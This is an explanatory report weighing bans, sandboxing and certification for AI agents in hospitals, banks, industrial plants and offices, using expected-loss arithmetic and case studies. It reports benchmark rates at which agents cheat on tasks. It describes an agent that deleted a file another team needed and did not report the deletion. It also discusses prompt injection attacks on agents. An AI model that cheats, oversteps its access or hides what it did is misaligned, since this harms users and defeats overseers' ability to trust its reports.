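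METR was examining whether an agent might one day help cause a catastrophe, which is much harder to assess than what a hospital would normally ask, such as whether the agent sends patient records to a stranger. But it would be premature to certify a general claim such as "this model is aligned". Cotra argues that companies do not yet make standardised claims about risk that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute, and that the methods for measuring risk are not settled.

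### Large differences between products

The best argument for certification is that agents differ greatly, and assessors can measure some of the differences. Gray Swan's tracker, launched on 1 December 2026, has 17 tests, one of which measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a case of agent-initiated harm in which an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

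Across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent. The other 18 models fell between them. Banning all agents treats these two models alike, as does allowing all of them. A bank could instead refuse any agent whose model cheated in more than, say, 5 per cent of runs.

Knowing who made a model would be a poor substitute for the test, because rates differ between models from the same company. Google's Gemini 4 Neon had a rate of 8.0 per cent, far below Gemini 3.8 Flash. Anthropic's rate fell from 14.1 per cent for Claude Opus 5 to 4.1 per cent for Opus 5.5. Choosing the most capable model would not replace the test either. AISI tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic on hacking exercises and found that cheating was unrelated to capability, according to CyberScoop. AISI's researchers suspect that training methods are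 responsible.

All five of those models tried to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1 per cent for GPT-5.4, and Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) gives 12.6 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 7.8 per cent for Claude Mythos Preview. These rates are much closer together than Gray Swan's, perhaps because AISI tested models from only two companies.

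Small differences in Gray Swan's ranking mean little. The plausible range for Opus 5.5 is 1.2 to 7.8 per cent, so its true rate could be close to that of several models above or below it. The count also depends on recognising a cheat. Efroni (2026) warns in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* that human inspectors and AI judges can both be unreliable, and therefore builds tasks with loopholes that a program can monitor. Kouremetis found cheating in 37.1 per cent of successful runs under ordinary instructions, while an earlier NIST audit found it in 0.3 per cent of records from the same benchmark. The two figures have different denominators, but that alone is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

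A good score on one test also doesn't guarantee a good score on another. Google's newest models were among the strongest at resisting prompt injection, although OpenAI's and Anthropic's had cheated less. One overall grade would hide this difference. A hospital worried about letters containing malicious instructions should look at the prompt injection results first.

Gray Swan has commercial ties to the industry it tests. It sells private evaluations to AI developers and is working on new tests with Nvidia, whose models it ranks. Co-founder Zico Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024, and OpenAI's models took the top four places for cheating. Gray Swan says it pays for the public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest. It also publishes its data, so outsiders can look for oddities, though they cannot fully repeat tests whose questions are private.

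### Do certificates predict security?

No public data yet show whether certified agents cause fewer incidents, because the schemes are too new. Older certificates have a mixed record.

Cyber Essentials, a British government scheme begun in 2014, certifies that an organisation has five basic protections, including firewalls and prompt security updates. The basic certificate relies on a questionnaire, and a higher level adds a technical test. Both certificates last a year. The government reports that organisations with these protections make 92 per cent fewer claims on cyber insurance.

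Much of that difference may come from which companies apply for certification. Those that do probably have better-trained staff and more careful managers, and might have had fewer claims anyway. The figure is still encouraging, because the five protections block common attacks in ways that engineers understand, so they probably have some effect.

Certification can be a poor sign of trustworthiness, as website seals show. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2011), Benjamin Edelman, then at Harvard Business School, found that sites with a privacy seal from the company TRUSTe were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one. He judged the sites by independent tests for problems such as spam and harmful downloads. Edelman argues that dubious sites are keen to apply because they have the most to gain from a seal, and a lenient certifier accepts them.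 A seal from the Better Business Bureau, which was harder to get, did not have this problem.

TRUSTe also did a poor job of monitoring the sites it certified. In 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission announced that the company had skipped its promised yearly check more than 1,000 times between 2006 and 2013. Visitors to those sites saw a current seal and could not tell that the check had been skipped.

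A weak seal for agents could attract the same kind of applicant. Makers whose agents banks already block would have the most to gain, and a questionnaire would not keep out the bad ones. Publishing every applicant's test results, including failures, would make a lenient certifier easier to spot.

The value of certification also depends on what the assessor checks. Cyber Essentials covers protections that are either in place or not, and the limits in a sandbox are similar. An assessor can try to make the referral agent email an address outside the hospital's directory and see whether the mail server refuses. If it does, it will refuse whatever model the agent uses next year, unless someone changes the setting.

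## When does a ban work better than sandboxing or certification?

A ban on AI agents works best when a single incident would be very damaging, few people would break the ban, and the institution loses little by doing without agents. Sandboxing works better when agents are useful and many staff would use them secretly if the institution banned them. Certification can supplement either approach. For example, an institution could allow only certified agents into the sandbox. An institution can compare these options by estimating what each would cost it in an average year.

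### Expected yearly loss

The expected yearly loss has three parts:

Expected yearly loss = (incidents per year × damage per incident) + forgone benefit + running cost

The forgone benefit is the value of the work agents would have done. The running cost covers enforcement, software and the staff who look after it.

All the figures in this example are invented, because nobody has published reliable incident rates. An institution has 1,000 staff who want to use an agent, and each would gain the institution $2,000 a year by using one. People who use an unrestricted agent against the rules cause one incident a year for every 500 users, while people who use a sandboxed agent cause one for every 2,500. Each incident costs $5 million.

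Suppose the institution bans agents. The ban costs $0.1 million a year to run, and 20 per cent of the 1,000 staff evade it. Those 200 people cause an average of 0.4 incidents a year, at an expected annual cost of $2.0 million. The 800 who obey forgo $1.6 million of benefit. The total loss is $3.7 million a year.

A sandbox costs $0.6 million to run, and 5 per cent of staff evade it, perhaps because its limits get in their way. The 50 evaders cause 0.1 incidents and the other 950 staff cause 0.38, which together cost $2.4 million. If the sandboxed agent is as useful as an unrestricted one, the institution loses no benefits from sandboxing it, and the total cost is $3.0 million.

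Each year, the ban prevents 0.08 more incidents than the sandbox but costs $1.1 million more in lost work and running costs. It is the better choice only if an incident costs more than $13.75 million ($1.1 million divided by 0.08).

Evasion can reverse that result. One evader causes as many incidents as five sandboxed users, so if more than 24 per cent of staff evade the ban, the ban leads to more incidents than the sandbox. Above that rate, a higher cost per incident strengthens the case for the sandbox. An institution that fears a catastrophe should therefore find out whether its staff would obey a ban before relying on one.

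Now suppose the institution allows only certified agents, and only in the sandbox. Certification halves the incident rate among permitted users to 0.0002 and raises the running cost to $0.9 million, while evasion stays at 5 per cent. The loss falls to $2.35 million. A ban that only 5 per cent of staff evade would bring a loss of $2.5 million, but the ban's loss is the smaller one if an incident costs more than about $5.8 million.

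The table shows which option is cheapest at different levels of damage per incident. It adds the option of no restriction, under which every user is as risky as an evader.

| Option | Incidents a year | Loss at $0.2m per incident | Loss at $5m | Loss at $20m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 2.00 | $0.40m | $10.00m | $40.00m |
| Ban, 20% evade | 0.40 | $1.78m | $3.70m | $9.70m |
| Ban, 5% evade | 0.10 | $2.02m | $2.50m | $4.00m |
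| Sandbox | 0.48 | $0.70m | $3.00m | $10.20m |
| Certified agents in a sandbox | 0.29 | $0.96m | $2.35m | $6.70m |

### What the comparison leaves out

The example assumes that every incident costs the same, but a sandbox should also make incidents smaller. If incidents inside it cost half as much as others, the loss with a sandbox falls from $3.0 million to about $2.05 million.

Correlated failures strengthen the case for the ban. The 950 sandboxed users probably share one model and one set of controls, so a single flaw or bad update could affect them all at once. The average number of incidents per year might stay the same, but an institution that can absorb one incident every two years may not survive twenty in one night. Limiting the number of agents that share the same software would reduce this danger.

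The incident rates also stay fixed in the example. In practice, they change as staff get better at supervising agents, engineers repair the sandbox after each failure, and attackers improve.

Outsiders may bear much of the damage from a security breach. If a hospital leaks a patient's diagnosis, the patient suffers whether or not the hospital pays a fine. An institution that counts only its own losses will permit agents too readily, so regulators have a reason to impose a ban that the institution wouldn't choose.

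The evasion rate may be the least certain input. In one survey, two-thirds of office workers admitted to secretly using banned AI tools. That would be far above the 24 per cent limit, but the survey figure includes chatbots. An institution can repeat the calculation with several plausible rates. A ban is a risky choice if it works better than the alternatives only at the lowest rate.

### Four settings

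The inputs differ so much between settings that a large institution may need several rules. The table compares four common cases.

| Setting | A serious incident | Can anyone undo it? | How enforceable is a ban? | Best rule for now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial control | Damaged equipment or injured people | Often not | Very | Ban agents from control; allow advice from outside the control network |
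| Bank payments | Money sent to a thief | Sometimes | Fairly for the bank's own agents, poorly for customers' | Human release of risky payments; read-only access for customers' agents |
| Patient records | Leaked or altered medical details | A leak, never | Fairly | Ban by default, with approved exceptions in a sandbox |
| Routine office work | A wrong email or a lost file | Usually | Poorly | Sandbox |

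Industrial control is the clearest case for a ban. Operational technology is the equipment and software that runs physical processes, such as the pumps in a water plant. In December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries, including CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate, published *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*. It warns that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in such settings. It also advises operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a human is involved, because a problem can escalate before anybody notices.

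A ban on AI control of the plant still allows much of the benefit, because AI can analyze the plant's data without controlling its equipment. The guidance recommends sending data out of the control network for analysis, with no permanent connection back in. In its example, an AI system predicts generator failures 30 days ahead and maintenance staff decide what to do. A wrong prediction might lead them to replace a part too early, which wastes money but harms nobody.

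A ban also has less of a downside here because conventional automation already runs most plants. Certification is a weak alternative for now. CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate warn that AI systems may not meet the strict safety standards these plants require, and that current international AI standards mostly cover ordinary computer systems. They also worry that staff who rely on AI will forget how to run equipment by hand. The US Interior Department's pilots lost some of their skills under a ban on drones, but a ban in a control room could help preserve skills.

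Hospitals have control systems too. The American Hospital Association (2025) pointed out that the same guidance can help hospitals with energy control, ventilation and life-safety systems. A hospital might reasonably ban agents from controlling its ventilation while allowing them to book appointments.

A blanket rule suits bank payments less well because some are harder to reverse than others. Moving money between a customer's own accounts is easy to undo, but a thief can empty an account within minutes of receiving a transfer. The Australian Signals Directorate, in guidance on AI agents written with five other agencies, recommends classifying actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. People should approve the dangerous ones, and the agent must not decide which those are. For instance, a bank's own agent could prepare a payment to a new recipient, and an employee could release it.

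The same guidance suggests that several agents could jointly approve actions with moderate stakes. That would help if the agents made different mistakes, but if they all run on the same model, one planted instruction might fool them all. A bank should therefore not treat their agreement as equivalent to a second employee's signature.

A ban on payments that customers' agents make with a shared password is sensible, even though banks can only partly enforce it. But customers have more reason to evade the ban if their bank also blocks every other form of access, so banks should offer agents read-only access. Once a bank can issue agents their own credentials, it could also permit small payments to approved recipients.

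Patient records need stricter rules because a hospital can't make a leaked diagnosis secret again. The six agencies' advice to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks would rule out nearly all work with patient records. That seems right for an assistant that can search everyone's medical history, but too strict for a referral agent that sees one patient's contact details and past appointments. A hospital could ban agents from its records system by default and make exceptions for narrow jobs after testing each agent in a sandbox.

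The exceptions should probably not let an agent edit clinical notes. Deleting an allergy from a patient's record could kill the patient, and the agencies list deleting critical records among the actions that need human approval.

Sandboxing is usually the best choice for routine office work, such as drafting minutes, filling in expense forms or sorting enquiries from the public. Many people gain a little from using agents for these tasks, most mistakes do little harm, and a ban is hard to enforce when agents are built into browsers and office software. The agencies also suggest considering whether a repetitive task is worth doing at all, since dropping it may carry less risk than automating it.

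Office work can still be dangerous if the agent has access to sensitive material. The purchasing clerk's mailbox contains rival companies' bids, so a ministry should treat it more like a patient record than a folder of meeting minutes. An ordinary task can also cause irreversible harm, as in the gym-booking case. That case led the Australian Signals Directorate to advise individuals as well to restrict agents to low-risk tasks.

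### Is it worth waiting?

A temporary ban can be sensible even when a permanent one would sacrifice too many benefits, because it lets an institution avoid harm it may be unable to undo and still adopt agents later. If knowledge is improving, waiting also lets the institution decide with better information.

The MIT economists Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, put this argument into a mathematical model. Each sector of the economy can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to be harmful, and some sectors that have switched will then be unable to go back. As time passes without a disaster, people become more confident that none is coming. In simplified form, a sector should switch when:

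This year's gain > chance of a disaster this year × chance of being unable to switch back × lasting loss

Sectors where the technology could do little harm should adopt it early, and dangerous ones should wait. Companies that bear only part of the harm will adopt it too soon. Acemoglu and Lensman prove that a government can improve on this by barring sectors above a suitable level of potential harm from adopting the technology until a set date. They call such a rule a "regulatory sandbox", but it is a temporary sector-specific ban, unrelated to technical sandboxing.

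In their illustration, there is a 20 per cent chance that the technology is disastrous, a disaster takes 20 years on average to appear, and half the sectors using the technology cannot switch back. The best course is to bring the technology to every sector over about 40 years, or almost 60 if it improves faster, because a more capable technology can also do more damage. These figures are not forecasts for AI agents, and the results depend heavily on the numbers assumed.

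With the same numbers, one year without a disaster reduces the estimated chance of one from 20 per cent to only about 19 per cent. A one-year ban can therefore be worthwhile only if somebody uses the year to learn more than that, for example by testing agents or building better limits.

The main objection to a ban is that it stops people from learning about a technology by using it. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) assumes that people discover harm only through real use, and sooner when use is wider. Under that assumption, waiting reveals nothing about harm. If adoption is reversible, it can be best to adopt quickly even when the technology looks slightly harmful on average.

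In an invented example, an agent would save an office $1 million a year but has a 40 per cent chance of a hidden fault costing $3 million a year. The expected result of the first year is a loss of $0.2 million. By the end of that year, the office knows whether the fault exists and stops using the agent if it does. There is a 60 per cent chance that it doesn't, in which case the office gains another $1 million in the second year. The expected gain over both years is $0.4 million. If the office could not stop using the agent, it would expect to lose $0.4 million. Gans finds that a limited start can be best when adoption is irreversible.

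Both kinds of learning apply to agents. Researchers have found many prompt injection weaknesses in simulated offices and banks, where no real customer could lose money. But probably nobody has designed a test for an agent that takes a stranger off a gym's waiting list. Staff also learn to supervise agents mainly by doing it, and developers improve their tools after customers complain.

A sector-specific ban has an advantage over a general one because people can keep learning about agents in other sectors. Hospitals can wait while ordinary offices use agents and report what goes wrong. Hospitals will learn less from these reports about problems particular to them, such as a misread referral letter, so eventually a few hospitals need to run trials.

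A cap on the number of users is a compromise between a ban and unrestricted use. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model a company that learns both by using a technology and by waiting, and that cares less about harm to others than society does. The regulator limits the company to the rate of expansion it would choose using only its own information, and updates that limit as evidence arrives. A company that learns something worrying can expand more slowly. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that this rule gives the best guaranteed result when the regulator doesn't know what the company will learn. They add that slower expansion gives more time to develop safeguards.

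*Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), an earlier paper of theirs, reached a similar result with a strict quota on experiments and a fixed tax. A hospital group could apply the idea by starting with 20 users at one clinic and raising the limit at each review. But the model assumes that nobody breaks the limit. The hospital can count the agents it has issued credentials to, but not the copies of OpenClaw on doctors' home computers.

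### The House of Representatives and Copilot

Two American institutions have lifted restrictions on AI tools. Both cases mainly involved chatbots, which do less on their own than agents, so the cases only partly test the arguments about waiting.

In March 2024 the US House of Representatives banned its staff from using the commercial version of Microsoft's Copilot assistant. The House's cybersecurity office was worried about "leaking House data to non-House approved cloud services", according to Reuters' *US Congress bans staff use of Microsoft's AI Copilot, Axios reports* (2024). The Decoder's *US House of Representatives bans Microsoft's AI assistant Copilot for congressional staffers* reported that the House was still reviewing a government version, and that Microsoft planned to release more secure tools for public agencies that summer.

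About a year and a half later, the House adopted Copilot in stages. According to Axios' *Microsoft Copilot AI lands in the House* (2025), technical staff began testing it in June 2025, some early adopters and leadership staff followed in September, and the House planned to offer up to 6,000 licences for a year. The product came with "heightened legal and data protections". FedScoop reported that the deployment would be a one-year pilot.

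This case supports a temporary ban when the objection is specific and the supplier can fix the problem. The House objected to where its data went, and it later accepted a version with stronger protections. Meanwhile, Microsoft could learn from customers elsewhere. But no public evidence shows that the ban prevented a leak or needed to last 18 months. Price may also have influenced the House's decision to accept the new version, since several AI companies were offering their products to the government for $1.

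The replacement also brought a different danger, because staff can connect the new Copilot to their email and stored files. Keeping data on approved servers does not by itself prevent prompt injection attacks such as EchoLeak. Before lifting a ban, an institution should therefore assess the product it will permit, including any new access, as well as whether the supplier has resolved the original objection.

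### New York City's schools

New York City's school system put ChatGPT on its list of restricted websites soon after the chatbot's release in November 2022. David Banks, the schools chancellor at the time, explained that schools could request access, so the restriction was an approval requirement, though news reports called it a ban. In May 2023, Banks announced in *ChatGPT caught NYC schools off guard* that the city would encourage teachers and students to explore the technology. He wrote that "knee-jerk fear" had overlooked its potential, but that the initial caution had been justified.

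People could still learn about ChatGPT under the approval requirement. Banks describes a Queens middle school where students asked ChatGPT questions and then researched whether its answers were accurate. The city consulted teachers with such experience before changing its policy. However, Banks does not report any results for students' learning or cheating, or describe any test that ChatGPT had to pass before the restriction ended.

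Three years later, the city imposed much broader restrictions. Its guidance had allowed students to use AI with caution, and in spring 2026 more than 250 education experts called for a five-year moratorium, according to Fortune's *Mamdani to New York City kids* (2026). On 2 September the city announced a one-year moratorium on generative AI for students from preschool to eighth grade. The moratorium affects nearly 600,000 children, about two-thirds of all students, according to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026). Klein's *New York Restricts AI in Elementary and Middle Schools* (2026) describes it as part of a growing national movement to limit AI and screen time in schools.

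When restrictions returned, the city had a new mayor and chancellor, who were mainly concerned with how children learn, not with security. The return of restrictions therefore does not prove that lifting the first restriction was a mistake. But without agreed measures of success, the city could not easily show whether the permissive years had helped or harmed students.

Under the 2026 policy, up to 50,000 high school students may take part in five supervised pilots, most of them for less than an hour a week. A coalition of students, teachers, parents and others will study the effects and make recommendations by April 2027. However, the moratorium covers younger children, and results from sixteen-year-olds may be a poor guide to what an eight-year-old should use.

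### What a ban should state

A ban on agents should define its scope by function and by system. A hospital group might forbid any AI agent from connecting to its patient records, whether the agent runs on a hospital computer, a doctor's phone or a contractor's server. New York's policy applies to any student software that includes generative AI, so a school cannot keep a program just because AI is only one of its features. The policy also covers community organisations that teach in school buildings during the school day. The hospital's ban should likewise cover agents inside approved software and the outside firms that handle its records.

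Exceptions should protect people whom the ban would especially harm. New York still allows assistive technology for students with disabilities and tools that English learners need. A hospital could let a blind doctor use an agent to operate software the doctor couldn't otherwise use, and let its security team practise with agents on a test network. Each exception needs a purpose, an expiry date and a named person to approve it.

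The order should also name a permitted substitute, so that staff have less reason to evade the ban. When the House restricted ChatGPT in 2023, it banned the free version but allowed limited use of the paid one. New York's teachers can still use approved AI tools to plan lessons, but not to grade students. In the invented example, reducing evasion from 20 to 5 per cent saves $1.2 million a year if each incident costs $5 million, so the institution could afford to spend a good deal on a substitute.

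A review date makes the authority look at new evidence, but it doesn't guarantee a decision. The Interior Department kept its drones out of ordinary use for 17 months after its own review found the safeguards sufficient. The order should therefore state what happens if nobody acts. A ban on office agents could lapse unless the authority renews it with reasons, because an unnecessary ban wastes work every day and most mistakes these agents make can be reversed. A ban in a power station's control room should continue until the authority lifts it. A review every six months would suit agents better than one every few years, because developers release new models often. New York's recommendations are due before the next school year begins, which leaves time to act on them.

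The conditions for ending a ban are the hardest part to write. New York's policy, set out in *A Note from Chancellor Samuels*, gives a date for recommendations but no result that would end the moratorium. Without such conditions, suppliers don't know what to improve, and officials can keep a ban for reasons unrelated to the original danger.

An expected-loss calculation can provide a target incident rate. Suppose a leak of patient records would cost $20 million, 5 per cent of staff evade the ban, and the other invented figures stay the same. Replacing the ban with certified agents in a sandbox would be worthwhile only if permitted users caused fewer than about one incident a year for every 17,000 users. A hospital with 1,000 users could not confirm such a low rate by watching its own staff. Even at five times that rate, it would see an incident only about once every three and a half years.

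The hospital therefore needs conditions it can check sooner. It could lift the ban on its referral agent when:

- outside testers, who may change their attacks after each failure, have not made the agent reveal a record within an agreed number of attempts;
- the records system and mail server refuse forbidden actions, whatever the model outputs;
- staff have shown that they can process a day's referrals without the agent;
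- other hospitals have used similar agents for an agreed period and shared their incident reports.

Even then, the hospital should lift the ban gradually. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend giving agents more access and independence in stages, and withdrawing some of both if the agents fail. The hospital could begin with one clinic and specify in advance what would bring the ban back, such as a single confirmed leak or a new model that has not passed the tests.
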